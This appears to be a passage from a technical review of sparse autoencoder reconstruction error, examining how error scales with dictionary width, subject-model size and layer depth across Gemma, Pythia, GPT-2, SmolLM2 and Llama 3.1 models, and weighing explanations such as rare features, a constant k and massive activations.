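| Gemma 3 12B | 12, 24, 31, 41 | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 10, 50, 150 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16, 31, 40, 53 | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 10, 50, 150 |

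The full grid would contain 240 autoencoders for the base models, plus a fine-tuned version of each for the instruction-tuned models. Unlike OpenAI's comparison, it would show whether the size effect is the same in early and late layers, and whether it shrinks when more latents are active.

McDougall and colleagues trained with a loss that targets a chosen L0, but the autoencoders match it only approximately. The model card for the 4B version in Google's *Gemma Scope 2* repository gives the three settings as ranges of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 active latents, and each autoencoder's configuration file lists the exact value. L0 can double within the middle range, which would substantially change the number of latents required if Gemma 3 resembles GPT-4.

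Four widths also provide little data for fitting an error curve with three unknowns, A, b and E. With only one measurement to spare, the fit would pass close to the points almost regardless of whether the fitted floor was right. Comparing the widths needed to reach a target error within the measured range is safer than comparing exponents or floors. The team trained extra random seeds for one combination of width and L0 at these layers, which gives some idea of how much the error varies by chance.

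Errors from the two Gemma Scope collections are not directly comparable. For the Gemma 3 collection, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that are active too often. They also used Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation both alone and together with the rest. Both changes restrict the autoencoder and may reduce its accuracy somewhat at a given width. They apply to all five models, so comparisons within Gemma 3 remain fair in this respect. Unlike the table for the earlier collection, the table of autoencoders omits the number of training tokens, which anyone comparing slopes would need to find.

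McDougall and colleagues computed normalized error and delta loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, using the same method as Lieberum and colleagues. Their plot of error against L0 covers only Gemma 3 1B, where wider autoencoders and higher L0 both gave better reconstructions. The main text compares latent activation frequency across model sizes and depths, but not reconstruction quality. Google's 4B model card has no error figures either. The weights are public, so reconstruction quality could be compared across sizes and depths by running the released autoencoders on text, without training new ones.

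*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a smaller collection for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It covers Qwen3 1.7B, with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and Qwen3 4B. The main results are for the 1.7B model, and an appendix gives those for the 4B model. Comparing the two models could confirm or contradict the direction of the effect, but separating a scaling exponent from an error floor would require more than two dictionary widths.

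### How one direction can distort a size comparison

Normalized error divides by the variance of the activations. In many language models, most of that variance lies along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. This is caused by massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few token positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the first principal component's share of the variance in ten models, mostly at the middle layer, and trained TopK autoencoders with n = 4d and k = 64 on each model.

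The autoencoders reconstructed this direction almost perfectly. Less than 0.3% of their total error lay along it, so to a good approximation

normalized error = (1 − w) × content error

where w is the direction's share of the variance and the content error is the normalized error computed on everything else. On Qwen 2.5 7B, w is about 0.999. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance there and still missed 33% of the variance outside that one direction.

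Size comparisons are difficult because w differs between models of the same family. The last column below shows the normalized error, calculated from the measured shares, that each model would get if its autoencoder missed exactly 20% of the remaining variance.

| Subject model | Share of variance in one direction | Normalized error at a content error of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 93.4% | 1.3% |
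| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 0.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 6.0% |

Even with equally good autoencoders, Gemma 2 9B would have a 37% higher normalized error than Gemma 2 2B. If error falls with the number of latents at an exponent of 0.25 and has no floor, mistaking that gap for a difference in reconstruction quality would suggest that the 9B model needs 3.5 times as many latents. The distortion is reversed in Pythia, where the 1.4B model would look almost twice as easy to reconstruct as the 160M model. This could hide a real size effect.

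Lawson and colleagues' Pythia results seem largely unaffected by this problem. If 96.4% of the variance in their data were along one well-reconstructed direction, an error of 0.106 on the 1.4B model would imply a content error near 3, three times as bad as always predicting the mean. Their autoencoders can't be that poor, so the direction must account for much less of the variance in their data, probably because they standardized the activation vectors before encoding them. OpenAI's scaling of the vectors to length 1 offers similar protection.

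The Gemma collections are more vulnerable because their normalization uses only one constant. The first collection leaves out the start-of-text token, which may help a lot or very little. Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position cut the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. For the Llama model, including or excluding that one token could change the normalized error about thirtyfold without changing the content error.

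On Gemma Scope 2, Delisle and Tan found a content error about 2.1 times the normalized error, which corresponds to a share of roughly 52%. For a size comparison, the average share matters less than whether it is the same in all five Gemma 3 models. A simple remedy is to find the direction from a sample of activations, remove it from both the activations and the reconstructions, and compute the error on what remains. A comparison of the Gemma 3 models should report this error alongside the usual normalized error.

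### How much the error depends on the training method

Two groups trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia 70M with the same width (32,768) and k (32) but got different errors. Lawson and colleagues reported an error of 0.097. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports explained variances of 0.70 to 0.82 across layers, with a mean of 0.75, which corresponds to an error of about 0.25. The gap between the two errors, a factor of 2.6, is twice as large as the biggest difference between any two Pythia sizes in Lawson and colleagues' table.

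The gap could have several causes. The second group trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, on 100 million tokens, and the two groups may have prepared the activations differently. Someone who attributed the gap to a shortage of latents would estimate, using an exponent of 0.25, that closing it requires more than 40 times as many. The second group's autoencoders had similar metrics for Pythia 160M and the 70M model, so with the same method, the effect of model size between these two small models was too small to stand out.

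The coordinates in which researchers measure the error can also change the ordering of models. Lawson and colleagues repeated their training after passing each residual vector through a tuned lens, a learned linear map that translates a layer's activations into the form the final layer uses. The error, measured on the translated vectors, fell from 0.097 to 0.030 on Pythia 70M, but only from 0.106 to 0.088 on the 160M model and from 0.081 to 0.073 on the 410M model. The 160M model's error was 9% above the 70M model's in the original coordinates and almost three times as high in the new ones.

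Smaller changes to training also affect the error at a fixed width and k. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The content error fell by 33.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% on the other models they tested. At an exponent of 0.25, achieving the same reductions by widening the autoencoder would take about five times as many latents for Qwen and between 3% and 22% more for the others.

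The benefit therefore depends heavily on the subject model, so switching methods would also change the apparent difference between models. The starting values also matter. When Delisle and Tan began training on GPT-2 with one latent already pointing along the dominant direction, the median content error rose from 0.149 to 0.165, about as much as if a third of the latents had been removed.

*Aligned Training* (2026) reports lower error than standard training on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and at every sparsity level tested. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) describes a TopK autoencoder that learns to reconstruct with any number of active latents (k) up to 128. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, it matched or beat autoencoders trained separately for k = 32, 64 and 128.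 Such a design could reduce the compute needed to compare sizes, because one training run per width would give the error at several values of k.

Other changes barely affect the error. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard encoder on Qwen3 8B with encoders that score each latent by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation. With 65,536 latents, the explained variance differed by at most 0.4%. The number of latents can also overstate a dictionary's usable size. In the same paper, tripling the standard encoder's dictionary at the same L0 raised the share of dead latents to 89.4%, so most of the added width was unused.

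Vafaii and colleagues made a more radical change with BeFOND, which has no trained encoder. It finds the active latents for each activation through repeated updates, in which latents that explain the same part of the activation compete. It also adjusts the dictionary in a way meant to keep rare features from being learned more slowly than common ones. The team tested it on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at widths from 16,384 to 524,288. For Gemma, they reported scores for detecting concepts and for editing one attribute without disturbing others, but not reconstruction error, so the results can't show whether BeFOND reaches a given error with fewer latents.

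The value of extra width can depend on the method. Over that 32-fold increase in width, the accuracy of detecting a concept from one latent rose from 77.1% to 78.9% with BeFOND and from 76.7% to 77.3% with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that shares out the active latents across a batch of tokens. The editing score rose from 0.786 to 0.827 with BeFOND and from 0.729 to 0.748 with BatchTopK. But BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train at each width, so a fair comparison on a fixed budget might use a much wider BatchTopK dictionary.

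## Why larger models need more latents

Results from OpenAI's GPT-4 series and, less clearly, the Pythia models suggest that larger subject models need wider autoencoders when the number of active latents (k) is held constant. Neither set of results shows why. A larger model might represent more features, or a constant k might be a tighter limit in a wider residual stream. Some features might be curved surfaces that each use up many latents, and part of the activation might have no sparse structure. These explanations could all be true, but they have different implications for what happens when k changes and how much extra latents will help.

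### More features, many of them rare

A model with more knowledge has more to represent. Gao and colleagues reasoned that GPT-4's broad capabilities would require many sparse features. Most of the extra concepts a larger model represents are presumably rare, such as an obscure chemical or a minor programming library.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give this idea a simple mathematical form. They assume that features lie in orthogonal directions and that each one is either absent or present at one fixed strength, so a single latent captures it completely. An autoencoder with N latents then does best by learning the N most frequent features, and its error comes from all the rest. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency

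p_i ∝ i^−(1+α)

then the total frequency of the unlearned features, and with it the error, falls as N^−α. The scaling exponent b is just α, the number that describes how quickly features get rarer.

Small differences in α matter a great deal. With an endless list of equally strong features and no limit on active latents, reaching a normalized error of 0.20 takes about 360 latents at α = 0.25 and about 26,000 at α = 0.15. (This is arithmetic from the formula, not a measurement.)

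A larger model can have more features without having a worse exponent. Suppose it replaces every feature of a smaller model with two features, each half as frequent. Its autoencoder then needs twice as many latents to reach any given error, but the exponent stays the same. OpenAI's larger models also had a worse exponent, so if extra features are to explain the whole result, the feature frequencies in those models must also fall off more slowly, leaving more of the variance in rare features.

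There is fairly good evidence that autoencoders learn common features first. Michaud and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic that autoencoders learn concepts roughly in order of their frequency in the data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, saw the same order in synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions. About 20 directions were present at a time, and their frequencies ranged from about 6% down to 3 in a million. They then trained four types of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

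All four autoencoder types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three types only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. So an autoencoder can have one latent for every feature and still miss most of the rare ones. If that carries over to language models, we can't infer the number of features directly from the number of latents required.

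Extra latents don't always go to new features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites work by Bussmann and colleagues, which found that wider autoencoders learn some features that narrower ones lack, but also finer-grained versions of features the narrower ones already had. None of these studies counts features, or even estimates α, in models of several sizes, which would settle the matter. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from how autoencoders behave on one model at a time.

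### A constant k in a wider residual stream

OpenAI's comparison fixed k at 32. With k fixed, each active latent explains a smaller share of the variance when a model spreads that variance over more dimensions, regardless of what the model has learned. Random vectors provide a way to estimate how strong this effect could be.

Take a target vector that points in a random direction in d dimensions, and a dictionary of n random unit vectors. Projecting the target onto one dictionary vector captures, on average, 1/d of its squared length. The best of the n vectors captures more, about 2·ln n/d, because the largest of n random values grows slowly with n. Subtract that projection, search the dictionary again for the best match to what remains, and repeat until k vectors are in use. This procedure is greedy selection, and it leaves an error of about

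(1 − 2·ln n/d)^k

When 2·ln n is much smaller than d, this is close to the power law n^(−2k/d). Doubling the dimension at constant k halves the exponent.

| Dimension d | Active latents k | Error at n = 32,768 | Exponent 2k/d | Increase in latents that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 32 | 0.42 | 0.083 | about 4,000× |
| 4,096 | 32 | 0.85 | 0.016 | about 2 × 10¹⁹× |
| 4,096 | 171 | 0.42 | 0.083 | about 4,000× |

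At k = 32, the wider vector (d = 4,096) has twice the error of the narrower one (d = 768). Reducing its error to 0.42 by adding latents would take 32,768^(4,096/768) = 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, latents. Raising k in proportion to d, from 32 to 171, gives the same reduction without adding latents.

Real activations differ from this illustration because language models concentrate their variance in far fewer than d directions, and a trained dictionary lines up with those directions. The formula also slightly overestimates the best match at this width, and a more exact value gives errors of roughly 0.48 and 0.87. But the illustration reproduces both parts of OpenAI's finding, a higher latent requirement and a worse exponent, in data that contain no features.

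OpenAI measured an exponent of 0.04 for Gaussian noise at d = 768 and k = 32, about half the 0.083 in the table. Part of the difference is probably because a TopK encoder picks all 32 latents in one pass, whereas greedy selection searches again after every subtraction. Using ten times as many latents removes about 9% of the error with an exponent of 0.04, but 45% of the reducible error with GPT-2 small's exponent of 0.26. Real activations are therefore much easier to compress than noise, and the exponent must depend on more than the dimension of the stream.

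In the noise calculation, the exponent is proportional to k, so going from 32 to 512 active latents would multiply it by 16. In OpenAI's fit to real GPT-4 activations, the same change multiplies it by 1.7. If GPT-4's exponent depends that weakly on k, it probably depends weakly on d as well, which is another reason to expect a far smaller handicap from a constant k than the table suggests.

This explanation doesn't account for the higher error on Pythia 1.4B than on Pythia 1B, which has the same residual dimension.

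### Curved features that absorb many latents

Both explanations so far treat a feature as a single direction, but some features may need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues mention circular representations in the open model families Mistral and Llama, where the values of a feature lie around a ring in a plane. Michaud and colleagues call any multi-dimensional feature a feature manifold, and ask what an autoencoder does with one.

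Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. Four latents can reconstruct the circle. Each axis of the plane needs two because a latent can only add its direction, not subtract it. Autoencoders with 8 or 24 latents did slightly better by giving each latent its own short arc. Adding latents kept improving the training loss until there were dozens. Michaud and colleagues worry that a large autoencoder will keep dividing common manifolds into smaller pieces instead of learning rare features.

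To find out when this happens, they treat training as a choice of how many latents n_i to give each feature. The choice minimizes

Σ p_i · L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

where L_i is the loss on feature i. They adapted the calculation from a model by Ari Brill of how neural networks divide their capacity. If every feature's loss falls as n_i^−β, the best allocation gives feature i a number of latents proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)), which falls with rank as i^−(1+α)/(1+β). What happens as the autoencoder gets wider depends on whether that power is steeper than 1.

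If α is smaller than β, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the number of latents, N, and the error falls as N^−α, as it does without manifolds. If β is smaller than α, the most common features keep a constant share of the latents however wide the autoencoder gets. The error then falls only as N^−β, and the number of features learned grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents yield about five times as many features, and halving the error takes about a million times as many latents.

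A single manifold can cause an autoencoder to learn far fewer features than it has latents. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was a manifold and α was 0.5, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

This would explain the effect of model size only if larger models had more manifolds than smaller ones, or manifolds that were harder to cover. Michaud and colleagues did not compare model sizes. Their evidence concerns whether manifolds absorb many latents at all, and it suggests that they don't. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly, with β around 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. But every point on those spheres is the same distance from the centre, as if a feature always appeared at the same strength. When the team let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, which is more realistic, both ReLU and JumpReLU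 autoencoders stopped improving after about two latents per dimension.

Latents that share a small manifold should point in nearly the same direction, so Michaud and colleagues also looked for near-duplicate latents in Gemma Scope. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they found no large group of them. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. This check is better at ruling out crowding on circles than on high-dimensional spheres, where thousands of latents can still point in well-separated directions.

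They also tried to estimate α by sorting the latents of Gemma Scope autoencoders by how often they activate. The frequencies fell with a slope of −0.74 for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. The paper converts these slopes to an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. That conversion looks wrong, because frequencies in the paper's model fall as i^−(1+α), which would make α about −0.26 and −0.43. If α is negative, the frequencies of an infinite list of features sum to infinity, so the formulas no longer apply. A second estimate, which the team calls highly speculative, uses exponents from language model scaling laws and puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

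Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real autoencoders are in. Any α in that second range is larger than the 0.05 they measured on hollow spheres but far smaller than the effective β of manifolds that saturate quickly, so the regime depends on geometry that nobody has measured well. Their experiments also used autoencoders trained with a penalty on latent activity. OpenAI's comparison used TopK with a small constant k, where covering a manifold with one active latent instead of two frees a latent to represent something else. The incentive to divide manifolds finely could therefore be stronger with TopK. This would be simple to test on the same synthetic shapes.

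### Activations with no sparse structure

Gao and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind for the irreducible error in their fits. They suggest that an activation mixes components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones have worse scaling exponents. They measured the exponent for Gaussian noise because it is the extreme case. If a fifth of an activation's variance behaved like that noise, widening the autoencoder from 10,000 to 100,000 latents would reduce the noise part of the error only from 0.20 to about 0.18. A decline that slow is hard to distinguish from a constant over this range, so a curve fitted to the data would show irreducible error even though the error would keep falling as latents were added.

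A larger model would need more latents if a larger share of its activation lacked sparse structure. The fitted error floor would then rise with model size, and adding latents would be an inefficient way to reduce the error.

Engels and colleagues examined what makes up the leftover error in the Gemma Scope autoencoders and those for Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 247,000 activations from text, leaving out the first 200 positions of each context, and fitted a linear map from the activation x to the autoencoder's error on x. The part of the error that the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. A feature missing from the dictionary is still a direction in x, so a linear map can often predict the error it causes. Mistakes that the autoencoder itself introduces, such as giving an active latent the wrong value, depend on x in a more complicated way and mostly end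 up in the nonlinear error.

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the autoencoder. At the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, widening the autoencoder at constant L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly unchanged. The same was true for individual tokens, and wide autoencoders did badly on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones. Farther from the middle, at layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and 9 and 31 of the 9B model, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though this result is less certain because Gemma Scope has fewer autoencoders at those layers.

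Engels and colleagues extrapolated both trends to unlimited width for Gemma 2 9B. The total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain too. They attribute this linear error to a dense component of the activation, which no small set of directions can capture. That explanation fits OpenAI's account, but the nonlinear error fits it less well because Engels and colleagues think the autoencoder introduces most of it. If they are right, much of the error remaining at unlimited width comes from the sparse autoencoder rather than the subject model.

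The split is only approximately reliable. In one check, the researchers fed an autoencoder's own outputs back through it and added known amounts of noise. Noise added to the input had a correlation of 0.98 with the estimated dense component, and noise added to the output had a correlation of 0.90 with the estimated introduced error. In another check, they used sums of random vectors instead of autoencoder outputs, and the method did not behave as expected even without noise.

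Two further experiments examined the nonlinear error. In the first, a slower method of choosing the active latents, which searches for a good combination for each activation separately, reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. In the second, new autoencoders trained on each kind of error left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear error and 54% for the linear error. The nonlinear error was harder to explain, as expected, but the difference was modest. It presumably has some structure, since an autoencoder could explain two fifths of it.

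Synthetic data from Korznikov and colleagues give another reason not to attribute an error floor to unstructured noise in the activations. Their vectors were exact sums of sparse features with nothing added, yet autoencoders with the correct width and L0 still left 29% of the variance unexplained. The experiment used only one width, so it is unclear how much of that error would remain in wider autoencoders.

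This explanation accounts for the shape of the error curve on one model, but it doesn't fully explain the effect of model size. Nobody has shown that the dense or nonlinear share grows with model size, although Engels and colleagues' method could measure this.

### Autoencoders on models with random weights

If the latent requirement mainly reflected learned features, an autoencoder should have a very different task on a transformer that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 64 on five versions of each model:

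- the trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with each input token replaced by fresh Gaussian noise, so that a word never had the same embedding twice

In many settings, the random-weight models were close to the trained ones in reconstruction quality and in how well a language model could describe the latents. The version with noise in place of tokens was often far harder to reconstruct, even though its weights were fully trained.

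Much of what an autoencoder reconstructs seems to come from the text. Words recur, most are rare, and a network with random weights passes that sparse structure along. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for the linear case. If an input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz plus noise, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives WDz plus transformed noise, where WDz is a sparse combination of transformed features with the same coefficients z. In small experiments with word embeddings, the outputs of a random two-layer network were easier to reconstruct sparsely than its inputs.

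However, latents in the random models tended to activate on one or a few specific tokens, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range, especially in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual aggregate scores fail to show what training adds, not that autoencoders miss it.

Low reconstruction error therefore does not measure how many features have been learned, and a model that needs many latents has not necessarily learned many features. However, autoencoders with similar scores can still differ greatly in width. Korznikov and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160. With normal training, the autoencoders explained 85% of the variance. When every decoder direction was fixed at a random value and only the other parameters were trained, they explained 58%.

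Random directions thus explain about two thirds as much variance as trained ones, but their error is 0.42, against 0.15 with training. If error falls with the number of latents with an exponent of 0.25 and no floor, closing that gap would take roughly 60 times as many latents. The researchers also tried a version that let each direction drift from its random start, down to a cosine similarity of 0.8, and it explained 79% of the variance. They describe this as matching full training, but under the same assumptions, closing the remaining gap would take nearly four times as many latents. The gaps between Heap and colleagues' curves should also be converted into latent counts before anyone concludes that trained and random models have equal latent requirements.

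### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would repeat OpenAI's size comparison twice within one open model family, once with k constant and once with k proportional to d. In Pythia, one series would use k = 32 for every model, and the other would raise k from 32 for the 70M model to 128 for the 1.4B model, whose residual stream is four times as wide. Each series needs autoencoders of several widths, trained to convergence separately for each layer. Repeating both series on copies of the models with random weights would add a second contrast, because the copies have the same dimensions as the originals but none of their learned features.

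| Explanation | Size effect when k grows with d | Size effect in random-weight copies | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rare features | remains | mostly disappears | latents in larger models activate more rarely at equal width and L0 |
| Constant k in a wider stream | disappears | remains | no difference between models with the same d |
| Curved features | remains, perhaps weaker | unclear | more near-parallel latents in larger models |
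| Unstructured activations | remains if the unstructured share grows | unclear | larger dense or nonlinear error in larger models |

A preliminary version needs no new autoencoders, because the L0 targets in Gemma Scope 2 probably cover a wide enough range to match L0/d between neighbouring sizes by interpolation.

If the size effect vanished when k grew with d, that alone would not prove that the dimension was responsible. Larger models may also need more active latents because more features are present on each token. The random-weight copies help distinguish these explanations, since they have the wider stream without the additional learned features.

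## How reconstruction error changes from the first layer to the last

Comparisons between model sizes usually match layers by relative depth, which controls for the effect of depth but doesn't measure it. In GPT-2 small, which has the clearest published figures, reconstruction error keeps rising through the middle layers and peaks near the end. This contradicts the common summary that the middle layers of a language model are the hardest to reconstruct. The evidence from other models is patchier, and in one of them the error is lowest near the middle.

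### GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues measured normalized error across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. In the residual stream, the error was lowest at the early layers, rose steadily after that, and dropped at the end. Their layer-by-layer evaluations use 32,768 latents with k = 32, and these error measurements presumably do too.

Reconstruction error peaks at either the tenth or the eleventh of the twelve layers, 83% or 92% of the way through the network. The team writes in the text that the error drops only at the final layer, but in the plot's caption that it improves over the last two.

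The very long vectors at the first token position are unlikely to have produced this pattern. They are absent from the earliest layers and the last layer, so they could lower the measured error in the middle layers and hide a peak there. But every vector is scaled to length 1 and each context has 64 tokens, so the first position has only 1/64 of the weight. Even reconstructing it perfectly would lower the average error by less than 2%.

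Reconstruction error peaked in the middle, around layer 6, when the autoencoder reconstructed what each attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream. For attention, the error fell sharply at the final layer. This may be one origin of the claim about middle layers, but it doesn't describe error on the stream itself.

OpenAI's comparison of model sizes used a layer five sixths of the way through each GPT-4 family model, almost exactly where the error peaks in GPT-2 small. If error varies with depth in a similar way in the larger models, OpenAI measured each one near the layer that is hardest to reconstruct, and other layers would need fewer latents.

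Autoencoders for early layers need more tokens to converge, so training every layer on the same number of tokens tends to overstate the error in early layers. This makes error appear to rise less steeply with depth than it does. The best learning rate stayed within a factor of two across layers and block types.

Despite the low error at the final layer, Gao and colleagues found their early results there qualitatively worse than those at layer 8, and used layer 8 for the rest of their GPT-2 work. Their other measures of quality also changed with depth. Short token patterns explained the latents of later layers less well, but those latents matched known features more closely and affected fewer of the model's output predictions.

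### A second set of GPT-2 autoencoders

Joseph Bloom trained an independent set of autoencoders for the same model and published the numbers for each layer in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). They use the older ReLU design with its sparsity penalty. Each has 24,576 latents (an expansion factor of 32) and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text in contexts of 128 tokens.

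Bloom numbers each activation by how many layers it has passed through. Layer 0 is the embedding of the token and its position, and layer 11 is the input to the last layer, so the series excludes the model's final output. The errors below are one minus the published explained variance.

| Layers completed | Normalized error | L0 | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 12 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 15 | 83% |
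| 2 | 0.019 | 19 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.030 | 26 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.042 | 33 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.051 | 44 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 0.061 | 50 | 100% |
| 7 | 0.069 | 57 | 100% |
| 8 | 0.074 | 65 | 100% |
| 9 | 0.080 | 71 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.089 | 54 | 100% |
| 11 | 0.067 | 59 | 100% |

The error rises at every step up to layer 10, at 83% of the depth, and then falls by a quarter. This agrees with the caption, where Gao and colleagues report that the improvement occurs at the last two layers.

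The autoencoders differ in sparsity because Bloom used the same penalty coefficient at every layer. Activation vectors get longer with depth, and the squared error grows with the square of their length, while the sparsity penalty grows only in proportion to it. The penalty therefore has less effect relative to the error at later layers. Up to layer 9, the error rises even though the number of active latents (L0) also rises, from 12 to 71, so the error would rise more steeply if L0 were held constant.

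About a fifth of the dictionary's latents are dead at layers 0 and 2, while all of them are in use from layer 6 onwards. The early layers therefore reach their low errors with fewer usable latents overall, as well as fewer active latents per token.

The error peaks at layer 10, where L0 drops to 54 from 71 at layer 9. Fewer active latents would raise the error even if the two layers were equally hard to reconstruct. Under OpenAI's joint law for GPT-4, the same drop in L0 at this width raises the error by about 4%, while Bloom's error rose by 12%. L0 therefore probably explains a minor part of the increase, but this is only a rough check because the law describes a different model and a different type of autoencoder.

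Comparing layers 6 and 10 is a better-matched test of the claim about middle layers, because their L0 values are close (50 and 54) and neither has dead latents. The error at layer 10 is 46% higher than at layer 6. Layers 7 and 11 are similarly well matched, with L0 values of 57 and 59, and their errors differ by 3%, so after the drop, layer 11 is about as hard to reconstruct as the middle of the network.

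The sparsity penalty used to train ReLU autoencoders shrinks latent values, and one commenter on Bloom's post noted that the reconstructions fall further short of the original activations' length at later layers. Part of the error at later layers may therefore come from the penalty rather than the activations. But TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty, show a similar error profile across layers, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

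Another commenter pointed out that Bloom's formula did not subtract the mean activation. Bloom recalculated the figures for the two layers in question with it subtracted and got very similar values. The autoencoders were also trained on 128-token contexts and work properly only within that length, so the profile describes only the first 128 positions of a text.

Bloom summarized the pattern in a companion page of training curves, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, and suggested training larger autoencoders on the later layers. He based this on sparsity as well as error. With depth, more latents are active on each token, and the typical latent activates more often, possibly because the activations contain more features than the dictionary has room for. The first commenter proposed testing this by varying the number of latents and seeing how much of the gap closes.

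### SmolLM2, with an easy middle

Error follows a different pattern in SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers. The model card *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* describes one TopK autoencoder for each layer, all with identical settings, including 18,432 latents and k = 50. The error, measured as the fraction of variance left unexplained, is lowest at layer 11 (0.011) and highest at the final layer (0.127), with an average of 0.051 across all layers.

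These figures contradict the claim about the middle even more directly than those for GPT-2 small, and they also don't show the drop at the end. But they are weak evidence because they come from one model card with one random seed, and the 3.14 billion training tokens were split across 30 autoencoders, which is only about 105 million each.

The low error in the middle layers may also be an artefact of a dominant, easily reconstructed direction like those that Delisle and Tan measured. If such a direction held 91% of the variance at layer 11 of SmolLM2, and the autoencoder missed 12.7% of the remaining variance, its normalized error would still be only 0.011. The total error at the final layer is 12.7%.

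That share is well within the range Delisle and Tan measured, though they did not test SmolLM2. If the direction dominates in the middle of the network and fades at the end, as the long first-position vectors do in GPT-2 small, it could explain the whole difference between the two layers. A comparison of error across this model's layers would need the same correction as a size comparison.

### Llama 3.1 8B at two widths

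Llama Scope is useful here mainly because it has two dictionary widths at every layer. He et al. trained 256 autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Each layer has autoencoders for the residual stream, the attention output, and the MLP output, plus a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input. Each of these four has one dictionary of 32,768 latents and one of 131,072, which are 8 and 32 times the residual dimension.

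He and colleagues changed the usual TopK method in three ways. First, they let the lengths of the decoder directions vary, and they multiply each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction before picking the 50 largest as the active latents. The ranking therefore reflects how much each latent would add to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues instead rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step, then pick the latents with the largest values.

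Training also starts with 4,096 active latents, the same as the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and the number falls to 50 over the first tenth of the steps. Without this reduction, the latents at layer 15 did not start to activate until about a third of the way through training. The gradual reduction saves time, but both versions ended at the same reconstruction error.

After training, a JumpReLU-style threshold replaces the TopK rule. This change had almost no effect on sparsity or error across the 32 residual-stream autoencoders with the smaller dictionary.

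The first change could affect comparisons with other collections. When He and colleagues tried the original version with fixed lengths, explained variance fell by at least 0.05, though they suspect a bug in their copy of it. At an explained variance of 0.80, a drop of 0.05 raises the error by a quarter, which is more than half the difference between layers 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small.

The new autoencoders matched or beat the older ReLU type on explained variance, using about 50 active latents instead of 150, at layers 7, 15 and 23 (about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the model). The residual-stream autoencoders generally did better than those at the other sites. He et al. suggest that a single attention or MLP block often supplies only a small part of a feature, which makes the block's output look noisy.

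He and colleagues report that the wider dictionary explained more variance at the same L0 across layers and sites. They show the results for individual layers in plots rather than tables, and do not say whether quadrupling the width helped more at the layers with higher error.

A larger gap on such a plot would not settle that question, because the gap also depends on how large the layer's error was to begin with. If error falls with an exponent of 0.26 and no floor, four times the latents removes 30% of it at every layer. Explained variance then rises by 0.09 at a layer with an error of 0.30 but by only 0.03 at a layer with an error of 0.10, even though both layers have the same exponent. Comparing slopes requires the ratio of the two errors at each layer, not the difference.

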